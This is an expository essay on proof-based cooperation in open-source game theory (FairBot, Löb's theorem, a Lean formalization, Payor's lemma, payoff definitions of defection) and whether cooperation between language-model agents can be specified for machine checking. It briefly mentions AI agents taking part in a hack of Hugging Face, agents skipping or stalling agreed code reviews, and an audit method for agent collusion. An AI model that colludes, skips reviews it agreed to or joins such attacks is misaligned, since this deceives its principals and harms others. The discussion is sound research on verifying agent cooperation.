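# Can cooperation between AI agents be written as a machine-checkable specification?

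## Proof-based cooperation and the action it takes for granted

Open-source game theory is the study of games between computer programs that can read one another's source code before they act. Its best-known result is that two such programs can cooperate where ordinary game theory predicts that they will not, because each finds a proof that the other will cooperate. These small programs read some code, search for a proof and return a single letter, C for "cooperate" or D for "defect", so there is no difficulty in saying what counts as cooperation. The AI agents that companies now use write messages, run commands and change files over long tasks, and no single output stands for cooperation. To apply the proofs to such agents, someone would first have to define cooperation precisely enough for a machine to check it, and it is far from obvious that anyone can.

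### The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs

In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players each choose, once and without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, uses these payoffs, with the row player's payoff first in each cell:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
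| **Row defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives each player 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone, even though both would get 3 instead of 1 if they both cooperated.

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) has each player submit a program instead of choosing C or D directly, and a computer runs the programs together. The idea rests on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a list of instructions and a file that another program can read. Tennenholtz's example is two programmers deciding whether to open their private disk space to public use, where opening it counts as cooperating. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning that neither player can do better by submitting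 a different program.

Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the two players' files are identical and defects otherwise. When both players submit this program, both copies cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other player's copy defects and the deviator gets at most 1. Neither player gains by deviating, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium outcome of a game played once. As Oesterheld notes, McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988 had already found programs like this, which later authors call CliqueBot. Tennenholtz went further by showing that, with a longer program of the same design, the players of any finite game can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player at least as much as the others could hold that player down to.

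CliqueBot's weakness is that it compares source code. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the original defect against it, even though the code runs the same way. Writing the program in C++ for one player and in Python for the other has the same effect. A programmer could add a list of acceptable partners, but someone would have to work out in advance, by hand, which programs belong on it. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, concludes that a better cooperator would respond to what the opponent does, regardless of how its code is written.

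### FairBot and the Löb argument

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes FairBot, a program that cooperates if and only if there is a proof that its opponent cooperates with FairBot. The proof must be in Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. PA can be used to reason about programs because numbers can encode both programs and proofs. If PA proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, because that would require a proof of a false statement.

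The outcome is harder to see when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates only if there is a proof that the other cooperates, and neither program contains a line that would break the circle. Mutual defection and mutual cooperation both look consistent. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what happens in a version with a limit on proof length, and all of them either got it wrong at first or reached the right answer by an invalid argument.

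In fact the two cooperate, and the reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write ⊢ P for "PA has a proof of P", which is a remark about PA from outside. Write □P for the sentence of arithmetic "some number encodes a PA proof of P". Since □P is itself a sentence of arithmetic, it can appear inside PA proofs. Löb's theorem is then:

if ⊢ (□P → P), then ⊢ P.

PA proves "if P has a proof, then P" only for those P that it proves anyway, which is surprising because one would expect it to prove this for every P. When P is a contradiction, the theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: if PA proved its own consistency, it would also prove a contradiction.

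Let A be the sentence "FairBot₁ outputs C when given the code of FairBot₂", and let B be the same sentence with the names swapped. The proof, which Barasz and colleagues trace to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev, has five lines.

1. ⊢ (□A → B) ∧ (□B → A). This comes straight from the code. FairBot₂ outputs C if there is a proof that FairBot₁ outputs C, and the other way round.
2. ⊢ (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B). If both proofs exist, both programs output C. This only joins the two halves of line 1.
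3. ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). Anyone who has a proof of "A and B" can extend it by a step to a proof of A, and likewise to a proof of B.
4. ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). This chains line 3 to line 2.
5. ⊢ A ∧ B. Line 4 has exactly the form that Löb's theorem requires, with "A and B" in the place of P.

PA therefore proves both A and B, so each FairBot's condition holds and both output C. Neither program runs the other, so the regress never starts. The two FairBots also don't need to share any source code. They can be written in different languages, and can even search for proofs in different formal systems, as long as those systems have enough in common to carry out the argument above.

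FairBot as defined searches through proofs of any length, so nobody can run it. Critch's 2016 version stops after proofs of k characters and defects if it has found nothing. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call this program DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation"; it is also known as DupocBot. Every step in the Löb argument now uses characters, and the total has to fit within k. Critch proved a bounded form of Löb's theorem that accounts for this limit, and it follows that two copies of DupocBot cooperate once k is large enough. If k is too small for any proof to fit, the program defects even against an opponent that always cooperates. It also defects against a cooperating opponent whose code is too tangled for a short proof to establish that it cooperates. How large k must be for two copies to cooperate is still open, and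 Levine lists it among his problems for mathematicians. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, have since formalized the whole argument in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof. Their theorem also establishes that a threshold exists without computing it.

### Where the letter C enters the proof

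Löb's theorem holds for any sentence P, whether or not P is about cooperation. Cooperation enters the argument only in the sentences A and B, and therefore in line 1, where the proof uses the fact that a FairBot outputs C under a certain condition. The steps after line 1 would be valid for any other pair of sentences related in the same way.

Because Duclaux and colleagues wrote their proofs for a computer to check, they had to spell that sentence out. They write it as Plays(π, π′, a), meaning "program π, run on the source of π′, plays a". This is built on a formula of arithmetic, Run(x, y, z), which is true when the program with code x, run on input y, halts with output z. Two constants, one for C and one for D, can take the place of z. Their formal system contains nothing about cooperation beyond this notation and a single axiom about the constants, which states that one of them is 0 and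 the other is 1 but doesn't specify which.

They use the fact that C and D have no meaning in the proof system. Swapping the two constants throughout any proof gives another proof of exactly the same length, so swapping C and D everywhere in the code of two programs also swaps them in what the programs play. This swap turns DupocBot into CupodBot, "cooperate unless proof of defection", which sounds more generous. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other, so two copies of CupodBot must defect against each other, a result that Critch and colleagues had already derived directly from the bounded Löb theorem. In both cases, the programs play the action they are written to return on finding a proof. Mutual cooperation is the better outcome only because of the payoff table, which neither program mentions.

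Barasz and colleagues use an even simpler formalism. Each agent is an arithmetic formula with one free variable, which is replaced by the opponent's Gödel number. The agent cooperates if the resulting sentence is true and defects if it is false, and it has no other actions available.

The statement "this program outputs C on that input" assumes, first, that a run has one output. Tennenholtz requires every program to reach an instruction of the form "DO this action" and stop there. Duclaux and colleagues likewise admit only sets of programs that all halt against one another and return an action. Whatever a program does before it returns does not count. A DupocBot may search through billions of candidate proofs, but a slow one and a fast one that both return C have done the same thing.

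The set of possible outputs is also finite. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it has two members, so a proof that a program does not cooperate is also a proof that it defects. Adding randomness changes little, because the event that gets a probability is still the return of C. For example, Critch and colleagues describe a DUPOC that cooperates with probability q if it proves that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. They show that when k is large and q is at least one half, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1.

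FairBots can cooperate even if they differ in language, encoding and formal system. Oesterheld shows that programs of different designs can also cooperate with one another, given suitable settings. His examples are DUPOC, a variant that looks for a conditional proof, a stricter program called PrudentBot, and a program that usually runs its opponent and copies the result. But all of these programs must use C to mean the same action. Suppose one of the two programmers with the disks had used C as a label for "close the disk". A FairBot could correctly prove that this program outputs C, and would then open its own disk even though its partner had closed its own.

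Finally, the output takes effect automatically. In Oesterheld's definition, a player's payoff depends only on the two returned letters. Tennenholtz notes that the computer running the programs need not be the authority that carries out the chosen actions, but he treats the actions as simply taking place, in parallel. "Outputs C" would still be true if the disk were full or the permission failed to register. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses Markov games. In a Markov game, the world is in some state at each step, all the agents act at once, and the state and the actions together determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward each agent gets. An agent's choice may depend on the entire history so far. What an action does depends on the state in which the agent takes it, so knowing that agent 1 took action a is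 seldom enough to tell whether agent 1 helped.

These assumptions make a five-line proof possible, but each of them fails in a different way for the agents now in use.

### Agents, predicates and traces

A language model is a neural network that has learned to continue text from very large amounts of it. A language-model agent is such a model run in a loop by other software. The software gives the model a description of a task, and the model produces text that can include tool calls, which are commands such as "open this file" or "run the tests". The software carries out these commands, adds the results to the model's input, and runs the model again. Levine describes how, over a few years, chatbots that answered a prompt and stopped were succeeded by systems that browse the web, write and run code, and carry out complex projects.

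Such an agent does have source code of a sort, but reading it helps little. The agent's behaviour comes from the network's parameters, a very long list of numbers, and Lin and colleagues stress that other agents cannot make sense of them. They instead have language models write strategies as ordinary program code, which another model can read. This restores something like Tennenholtz's setting, but only for behaviour that somebody has managed to write as a program.

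A predicate is a condition that is true or false of a given object. For example, "is even" is a predicate of numbers, and "outputs C on that input" is a predicate of programs. A specification is a predicate that someone requires an agent's behaviour to satisfy. A claim is machine-checkable if a program that always terminates can check finite evidence for it, such as a Lean proof or the record of a short program running to its end.

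For an agent, a predicate often applies most naturally to a trace, the recorded sequence of events in one run. Depending on what somebody chose to record, the trace might hold only the agent's messages and tool calls, or also the text the model produced while reasoning, which can matter a lot. In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents took part in a hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to Levine, the researchers who investigated relied on readable transcripts of the agents' reasoning about how to carry out the hack.

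### Two agents and a shared library

Suppose two firms build their products on the same software library for reading and writing dates. Two language-model agents, A and B, help maintain the library, one for each firm. A change that one agent submits goes in only after the other has reviewed and approved it, and both have agreed to review properly. Agent A now submits a change of three hundred lines. Here are three things agent B might do.

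| Agent B's review | Final output |
|---|---|
| Reads the changed files, runs the tests, asks what happens when the input is empty, reads the corrected version, approves | Approve |
| Opens the change and approves it at once | Approve |
| Reads the changed files, finds that a check on malformed dates has gone missing, explains the fault | Reject |

The first and third reviews keep the agreement, and the second breaks it, so "approve" cannot stand for C and "reject" cannot stand for D. No other event in the trace would work either. Running the tests is a good sign in a review of three hundred lines of new code but pointless when the only change is to one misspelt word in a comment. The message "please add a test for this case" may be the most useful part of a review, or it may be the fifth such request in a week, sent to delay a feature that the other firm wants. Omissions matter too. If agent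 B never opened the one file with the fault in it, the only sign in the trace is a missing event.

The problem is just as great for agent A. When agent A reviews in turn, it faces different code, so a word-for-word copy of agent B's review would be worthless. Two FairBots cooperate by both outputting C, but two agents that keep this agreement may have no output in common.

The outcome also depends on more than the agent's action. After an approval, the library's software may still block the merge because an automatic test has failed or someone else has edited the same lines. A careful review can miss a fault, and a careless approval can do no harm if the code happens to be sound. The two parties may also disagree about what "properly" means. One firm may have told its agent that a review is complete when the tests pass, while the other told its agent that someone must have read every line.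 Each agent could then keep the agreement as its own firm understands it but break it as the other firm does, much like the programmer who used C for "close the disk".

A DupocBot for code review would review agent A's changes properly if it found a proof that agent A reviews its changes properly, and otherwise stop making the effort. To search for a proof, the program needs a precise statement to prove. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that statement is "agent A, run on my code, outputs C", which is easy to write. In code review, the programmer can still specify agent A and the code it is run on, but has nothing to put in place of "outputs C", because no single thing agent A writes or runs during a review can be picked out as the act of cooperating. The programmer could instead use a formal predicate on traces, provided it has the properties that a Löb argument needs, or leave the agreement in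 plain English and have another language model decide whether a given review meets it.

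## What a proof needs from any predicate that replaces C

To replace "outputs C" with a predicate on traces, we need to know which properties of C the proof of mutual cooperation uses. It uses very few, and a theorem by Duclaux and colleagues makes this precise. The theorem also has an awkward consequence for two agents whose makers mean different things by "cooperate".

### Swapping the letters

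The transposition theorem is their result that exchanging the constants for C and D throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length. It holds because their proof system, S, adds only those two constants and an axiom about them to Peano Arithmetic. Each logical step remains valid after the exchange because the rules of inference treat all constants alike. The axioms of Peano Arithmetic contain neither constant, so they don't change. The axiom about the constants becomes the same axiom with the constants exchanged, which S also includes as an axiom for this reason. The length stays the same because every symbol counts as one.

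This is harder to extend to programs, because a sentence in arithmetic refers to DupocBot by a code number. The number contains no C or D to exchange, so the swapped sentence would still be about DupocBot. Duclaux and colleagues solve this by giving each program a name with two parts: a number that the program shares with its mirror image, and the two constants in an order that identifies which of the pair is meant. Exchanging the constants then turns DupocBot's name into CupodBot's. It follows that swapping the letters throughout two programs swaps the letters they return.

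With this they settled a match that Critch and colleagues had left open, DupocBot against CupodBot. Swapping C and D throughout both programs turns each bot into the other and must also reverse what each program returns, so the two bots return different letters. DupocBot returns C only after proving that its opponent returns C, and S proves only true statements, so if DupocBot returned C, CupodBot would too. DupocBot must therefore return D and CupodBot C. This holds for every limit k on proof length, and in the payoff table above DupocBot gets 4 and CupodBot gets 0. Strictly, this is a result about S, whose axioms and names Duclaux and colleagues designed to be symmetric, while Critch and colleagues had worked with an unspecified extension of Peano Arithmetic.

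Suppose each of the two programmers with the disks wants to keep their own disk closed unless there is a proof that the other will open theirs. The first writes C for "open" and D for "close", so her program is DupocBot. The second uses the letters the other way round, so his program is CupodBot. The match ends (D, C), and both disks stay closed, since her D and his C both mean "close". With a shared alphabet and a large enough k, both disks would have opened. If both programmers submit DupocBot but read its letters differently, the result is worse, since both programs return C and only one disk opens. Better proof search would not help in either case, because everything the programs prove about each other is true and the mistake is in what the programmers take the letters to mean.

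### What the computer checked

Duclaux and colleagues formalized all of this in Lean. They represent a program as data built from a few basic instructions, such as "return this letter", "run that program" and "search for a proof of this sentence with at most k symbols". Another definition specifies what each program plays against each other program. The searches are finite but far too long to carry out, so Lean checks proofs about what the programs would return instead of running them.

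The Lean code has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas, and took two months to produce. The researchers designed the definitions and the statements, and language-model agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the rest. Lean checks every proof, so a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. Apart from Lean and an existing library of formal logic, a sceptical reader has to examine only ten definitions, including the length of a proof, the coding of programs as numbers and the rule for what a program plays.

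Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from those ten definitions, but no machine can check that the definitions describe what people had in mind. For a game with two letters, the definitions are short enough to read in an afternoon. A formal definition of "reviews the change properly" would have to be added, and it would probably be the hardest to read.

More than half of the code, about 96,000 lines, establishes one fact about S. If a sentence has a proof of length ℓ, then S can prove that it has one, using a second proof whose length grows no faster than ℓ¹⁶, and S can prove this conditional about itself. Logicians call the version without lengths, ⊢ □P → □□P, internal necessitation. Critch and colleagues had assumed a stronger bound, with the length of the second proof growing in proportion to ℓ, but the weaker bound is enough for the bounded Löb theorem.

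### The same argument for any two predicates

The derivation in this part is original to this reference. It adapts the argument Barasz and colleagues give for two FairBots by replacing "outputs C" with arbitrary predicates.

Let agents A and B each have the other's code, and consider the run in which they meet. Let P be the sentence "A's behaviour in this run meets A's specification", and let Q be the same for B. P and Q don't have to be similar. For example, P might be "A opens every changed file before approving", and Q might be "B runs the tests before approving".

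1. ⊢ □Q → P. If there is a proof that B meets its specification, A meets its own.
2. ⊢ □P → Q. The same with the agents exchanged.
The rest goes as it did for the FairBots. A proof of "P and Q" would contain a proof of each, so it would make both true, and Löb's theorem then gives ⊢ P ∧ Q.

The only hard part of the proof is establishing lines 1 and 2. First, the proof system must be able to express P and Q. This is easy if the specification is a check that a terminating program can run on a finished trace, because numbers can encode traces and arithmetic can describe the program. Length is a bigger problem, because in S a proof is always at least as long as the sentence it proves. Agent A therefore can't find a proof of Q unless its limit k exceeds the length of Q. A specification as long as a legal contract would use up much of that limit, leaving less for the rest of the proof.

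Line 1 also has to follow from A's code, which was easy to show with C. The system must prove that A will find a proof of Q if there is one, and that whatever A does next satisfies P. A FairBot next executes the single instruction "return C", which nothing can interrupt. But a language-model agent carries out an entire review, so somebody would have to prove that a network with billions of parameters opens every changed file. A more promising approach is to prove properties of ordinary software placed around the network, such as a program that withholds the approve command until the trace shows that every changed file has been opened.

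The proof also has to hold whatever B does, because line 1 starts from □Q, the existence of a proof about B, and not from Q itself. So once A has found that proof, it must be able to meet its specification on its own, and the system must be able to prove that A can. It isn't enough that A would in fact do so.

P and Q can be almost anything, but some choices go wrong. Critch and colleagues described a program called DIMCID, which defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". They expected it to cooperate with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a large enough k, it defects against every program. An "if" sentence is true whenever its first half is false, so DIMCID makes the sentence true by defecting. Löb's theorem then guarantees that a proof exists, whatever the opponent does.

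A badly chosen agreement could have the same flaw. Suppose A will review a change once it proves "at least one of us reviews this change". A's own review makes that sentence true, so the system proves that if the sentence is provable, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, the system then proves the sentence itself, and A reviews every change even if B never reviews any. To avoid this, the sentence A tries to prove has to be about B's part alone.

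It also matters whether an agent does its part after a search succeeds or after a search fails. Duclaux and colleagues describe CupodTrollBot, which looks for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot and cooperates if it finds none. It always cooperates against DupocBot, but for DupocBot to prove this within k symbols, it would need a proof that a search of length k fails. Whether such a proof fits within k symbols is an open problem about the length of consistency proofs. The same problem leaves 9 of the 78 pairings among their twelve programs undecided. An agent that does its part unless it finds something against its partner may therefore be harder to prove things about.

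The two firms don't need a common definition of a proper review, as long as each agent's specification provably includes what the other agent looks for. Suppose B delivers Q, while A looks for a proof of a slightly different Q′. If the system proves that Q implies Q′, then a proof of Q can be extended to a proof of Q′, and line 1 still holds. The same applies to what A delivers and what B looks for. If A's specification requires only that the tests pass, and B looks for a proof that A reads every line, B finds none and withholds its own effort. This is disappointing, but B has not been fooled the way the owner of an open disk was. A difference in meaning shows up as a missing proof once the firms have defined their terms using events that both record in the same way.

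### When each agent needs the other to have acted

Suppose now that each firm has written a change to the date library, and each change calls a function that the other one adds. Agent A has agreed to merge B's change with all tests passing, and agent B has agreed to do the same for A's change. Let P and Q say that they succeed. A can't get the tests to pass on B's change until A's own change is in the library, and only B can merge that. B is in the same position. Both are willing and both keep trying, so each succeeds exactly if the other does:

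⊢ P ↔ Q.

This looks like a stronger link than the one between two FairBots, but much less follows from it. The earlier argument fails here because, although the system can still derive □P and □Q from □(P ∧ Q), it now needs Q itself to derive P. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove "if Q is provable, then Q" only if it can already prove Q. No other argument can work either, since "P if and only if Q" is also true when both are false. In the library, that is the case where both merges wait forever.

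Making the agents search for proofs doesn't help either if A still needs B to have acted. A's code then guarantees at most "if Q is provable and also true, then P", which also holds when P and Q are both false. Removing one side's dependence on the other does help. Agent A could add a temporary placeholder for the function that its own change was going to supply. The tests on B's change would then pass without any action by B, and P would again depend only on A.

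### Promises that hold one step longer

Engineers who verify hardware and concurrent programs ran into the same circularity decades ago. They verify one component at a time, but each component works properly only if its environment, which includes the other components, does too. In assume-guarantee reasoning, they prove that a component guarantees some property if its environment does its part. Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, ask when two such guarantees, each of which depends on the other, together imply an unconditional one.

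Abadi and Lamport's example has two variables, c and d, which both start at 0. One process repeatedly copies d into c, and another repeatedly copies c into d. The first process guarantees that c is always 0, assuming that d is always 0, and the second guarantees that d is always 0, assuming that c is. When the processes run together, both variables stay at 0, so both guarantees hold. Abadi and Lamport point out that the same two programs also satisfy a different pair of guarantees. In this pair, the first process guarantees that c eventually equals 1, assuming that d eventually does, and the second guarantees that d eventually equals 1, assuming that c does. But when the processes run together, both variables still stay at 0, so neither ever equals 1.

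The difference is that "always 0" can fail only if some process is the first to change its variable, which breaks its guarantee while its assumption still holds. "Eventually 1" can fail without anything happening at any particular moment. Abadi and Lamport call such failures "sins of omission".

The obvious form of the promise, "if B keeps its part throughout, A keeps its part throughout", is too weak for this argument. Abadi and Lamport had used it in earlier work and found that it allows A to break its guarantee first as long as B breaks its own later. They replaced it with the requirement that A's guarantee must hold for at least one step longer than B's.

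This repairs the failure case for a "never" condition, such as "Never approve a change with an unopened file". Let Pₙ be the sentence "A has not broken its part in the first n steps", and let Qₙ be the same for B. P₀ and Q₀ are true because nothing has happened yet. Suppose the system proves, for every n, that Qₙ implies Pₙ₊₁ and that Pₙ implies Qₙ₊₁. Then P₁ and Q₁ follow, then P₂ and Q₂, and by induction neither agent ever breaks its part. Peano Arithmetic includes induction, so it can carry out this argument without Löb's theorem. Each agent may make its good conduct depend on the other's actual conduct, provided it depends only on past steps.

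This argument is closer to Löb's theorem than it first appears. A commenter on *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating*, a blog post about proof-based agents, suggests reading "provable" as "true at every earlier time". Line 1 of the general derivation, □Q → P, then becomes "if B has kept its part at every earlier step, A keeps its part now". FairBot becomes a player that cooperates until its opponent first defects and then never cooperates again. Löb's theorem becomes the ordinary induction principle that if something holds now whenever it held at every earlier time, then it always holds. The two arguments have the same form, but the agents need different evidence. An agent that relies on the past needs a record of what its partner did, while one that relies on proof needs its partner's code and can use it even in a first encounter.

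"Eventually" conditions are difficult because no agent breaks them at any particular step. If each agent agrees to eventually review every change, and each waits for the other to begin, neither has broken its promise after a thousand steps. A deadline creates a point at which an agent can fail but doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose each agent promises to finish its review by step ten. Under the stronger requirement, A must finish by then unless B has already failed, and B can't have failed before step ten. An agent that waits for its partner therefore doesn't meet the requirement, and anyone trying to verify its code will discover this. The deadline makes the deadlock detectable, but fixing it again requires an agent that can do its part alone.

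Some forms of circular reasoning can still be used with "eventually" statements. Tsay gives composition rules that allow them as assumptions. However, *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* examines several established rules and finds true statements about combined systems, typically "eventually" statements, that the rules can't prove. The two copying processes don't reach 1, so no sound rule could prove that they do.

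### Fairness without betrayal

Many people find it hard to picture the Löb argument as a line of thought that a player could follow. *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* defines fairness differently, following a suggestion by James Payor. A player betrays you if it defects even though there is a proof that you cooperate. A fair player cooperates if and only if there is a proof that its opponent won't betray it.

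In the notation above, B betrays A if □P is true and Q is false. "B doesn't betray A" is therefore □P → Q, and the new rule for A is to meet its specification on finding a proof of that. The general case then runs as follows:

1. ⊢ □Q → □(□P → Q). If B provably does its part, then B provably doesn't betray A.
2. ⊢ □(□P → Q) → P. This is A's rule.
3. ⊢ □Q → P. Lines 1 and 2 together say that A never betrays B.
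4. ⊢ □(□Q → P). Line 3 has a proof, so the system can also prove that it has one.
5. ⊢ □(□Q → P) → Q. This is B's rule.
6. ⊢ Q, from lines 4 and 5. P follows from line 3, since Q now has a proof.

The argument, which doesn't use Löb's theorem, is that a fair player never betrays anyone, the other player can prove this, and so the other player cooperates.

*Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2023) applies the same idea to groups of any size. It uses what Critch calls Payor's lemma, which says that if ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x. Here x is "everyone cooperates". Each member cooperates when it finds a proof that everyone would cooperate if there were a proof that everyone cooperates. The argument takes about six lines, compared with about eighteen for one that first proves Löb's theorem.

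The lemma requires less of the logic. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* points out that it needs only two rules: if a statement has a proof, then it provably has one, and a proof of "if x then y" combines with a proof of x to give a proof of y. It doesn't need internal necessitation, which requires the system to prove the first rule about itself and took up 96,000 lines of the Lean formalization. That might make agents with limited proof search much easier to formalize, although somebody would first have to work out the proof lengths. In the discussion below his post, Critch sketches a version with short, medium and long proofs but hasn't done the calculations.

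The limits matter because the new rule uses a statement of the form "If P is provable, then Q", which is also true when P is not provable. An agent that could prove that its own cooperation has no proof would therefore cooperate with anybody, including a partner that always defects. A reply in the same discussion explains that this can't happen when proofs may have any length. Proving that a sentence has no proof would amount to the system proving its own consistency, which a consistent system can't do. But it can prove that a sentence has no proof shorter than some fixed limit, so a version for real programs would have to keep the agent from cooperating on those grounds.

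The new definition doesn't make the requirements on the predicates easier to meet. Line 2 still requires that A, having found a certain proof, provably meets its specification whatever B does. Line 3 is the first premise of the Löb derivation, so any agent that is fair in the new sense already satisfies the old requirement. In the failure case, where A can merge only after B has merged, line 2 cannot be established, just as □Q → P could not. In a later edit to *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*, Payor wrote that his constructions may be closer to simply using Löb's theorem than he had thought.

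The new approach may be more useful where agents have only probabilities. *Comparing Payor & Löb*, a 2025 post, points out that Löb's theorem has no good probabilistic counterpart. Agent A can be almost certain that its forecasts about B are accurate and still forecast that B will skip the review, so A's confidence in its own reliability no longer leads it to conclude that B will do the review. Payor's lemma looks easier to adapt to probabilities, but the post does not give a decision procedure for that setting. It also notes that Critch's group strategy is a fixed strategy for a known game, which an agent can follow only if someone has already defined what counts as cooperating in that game.

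## Definitions of cooperation and defection by payoffs

The two actions in the Prisoner's Dilemma are already labelled "cooperate" and "defect". With a definition that worked for any game, anyone who knew the payoffs could calculate which actions were cooperative, and a specification for language-model agents could use the result instead of a label. The attempts at such a definition share the idea that defecting means gaining at the expense of a group. They all need more than the payoffs, because someone has to decide who belongs to the group and what baseline to measure its loss against.

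### Gain for one player and loss for the group

Turner (2020), in *What counts as defection?*, starts from a game in which Pⱼ is player j's payoff. A strategy profile s lists a strategy for every player, which may be a single action or a set of probabilities for several actions, and s₋ᵢ is the same list without player i. A weighting α gives each player j a number αⱼ, zero or greater, for how much that player's payoff counts. Player i's action a is a defection against the profile s and the weighting α if two conditions hold:

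1. Personal gain: Pᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ) > Pᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ).
2. Social loss: Σⱼ αⱼPⱼ(a, s₋ᵢ) < Σⱼ αⱼPⱼ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ).

Player *i* has an opportunity to defect if, while everyone else keeps to the profile, switching to *a* would raise *i*'s own payoff but lower the weighted total of all the payoffs. The players cooperate when they keep to the profile despite such an opportunity.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1 and equally weighted players, a player who switches to D from mutual cooperation gets 4 instead of 3 and lowers the total from 6 to 4, so the switch is a defection. When one player cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator's switch to D raises its payoff from 0 to 1 and lowers the total from 4 to 2. This is also a defection, although the player is only refusing to be exploited. Under mutual defection, neither player gains by switching, so neither switch is a defection.

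Turner also considers a version in which the highest payoff is 8 instead of 4. Switching to D against a cooperator now raises the total payoff from 6 to 8, so it doesn't count as defection, while switching to D against a defector lowers the total from 8 to 2 and does count. The game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but these results are close to the opposite of what most people would expect.

In Stag Hunt, two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can catch only together, and a hare, which either can catch alone. In Turner's example, each gets 4 if both hunt the stag and 2 if both hunt hares. If they split, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter gets 1. When both are certain to hunt the stag, neither can defect, because switching to the hare would lower the switcher's own payoff. Doubt about the partner makes defection possible. Suppose the first hunter hunts the stag with probability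 p. The second then expects 1 + 3p from the stag and 2 + p from the hare, so the hare gives the higher expected payoff if p is below one half. The expected total for both hunters is 4 + 4p if the second hunts the stag and 4 if the second hunts the hare. Hunting the hare is therefore a defection whenever p is above 0 and below one half.

The range of probabilities that makes an action a defection can be very narrow. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can turn or go straight ahead. With one set of payoffs, going ahead is a defection only if the other driver turns with a probability between 10/11 and 21/22. Below that range, going ahead doesn't raise the driver's own payoff, and above it, going ahead doesn't lower the two drivers' total payoff. Anyone applying the definition would need to know how likely the other driver is to turn, to within a few percentage points.

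Nobody can defect in a common-payoff game, where all players always receive the same payoff, because any change that helps one player helps them all. Nobody can defect in a constant-sum game with equal weights either, because the total payoff never changes. There is also no opportunity for defection against a Nash equilibrium, since no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

Cooperation requires an opportunity to defect, so it is also impossible in these cases. Two agents that work for one firm and want exactly the same outcome can't cooperate in Turner's sense, however well they work together. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use a separate term, miscoordination, for the failures of such agents. An agent that damages the shared date library at a cost to everyone, including its own firm, doesn't defect either, because it gains nothing.

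### The profile that an act departs from

Whether an act is a defection depends on what the players were supposed to do. The two firms that share the date library disagreed about whether a proper review means running the tests or reading every line. An agent that only runs the tests does its part under the first profile, but under the second it saves its own firm effort at the other's expense. The firms would have to settle which profile applies before they could use the definition.

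People run into the same difficulty. One commenter on Turner's post describes an experiment in which two people, AA and JW, repeatedly played a Prisoner's Dilemma with unequal payoffs. AA thought fairness entitled him to play D in some rounds to even out the payouts. JW thought both should always play C, and he played D to push AA back to C. AA didn't regard his own D's as defections, because the profile he had in mind included them.

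Another commenter proposed dropping the group's total from the definition and counting any profitable departure from the strategy the group expects as a defection. Turner asked whether it would then be a defection to propose an equal split of some resource, leaving everyone better off, when the expected strategy is that nobody gets any. The commenter answered that it would be if the group had agreed that nobody should get any, unless the agreement also allowed changes that hurt no one. Under Turner's own definition, the proposal can't be a defection, because an act that leaves nobody worse off never lowers the total. A third participant added that payoffs should already include the pain of broken expectations and any damage to future cooperation, so a split that takes resources from nobody may still lower someone's payoff.

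The second commenter then suggested separating two questions, whether a member follows the agreed strategy and whether it benefits or hurts the group. This seems right for code review. An agent that skips the agreed review of a corrected spelling mistake violates the agreement but may save both firms time. If the agreement makes every urgent repair wait a week, an agent that follows it hurts both firms. A specification could require an agent to follow the agreement or to benefit the group, but one predicate wouldn't cover both.

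Language-model agents don't come with a reference profile. "Review each other's changes properly" is too vague to serve as one, because a strategy has to specify what an agent does with any change it might receive. The firms could choose a reference agent, with a fixed model and fixed instructions, and use its behaviour as the profile. *Colosseum* (2026), a method for auditing agents that are meant to pursue a joint objective, takes a similar approach. It measures collusion as a drop in the joint objective compared with what the same procedure produces when no agents collude. It uses this baseline because nobody can guarantee finding the best possible outcome in practice. A reference agent would make the firms' baseline definite, but any agent no more careless than the reference agent would pass.

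### Weights and units

The second condition adds up the payoffs of different players. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, switching to D raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's by 3, whichever action the other has chosen. The switch lowers the weighted total only if the player's own weight is less than three times the other's. A firm that could justify a weight of three for itself and one for its partner could skip every review without defecting under this definition.

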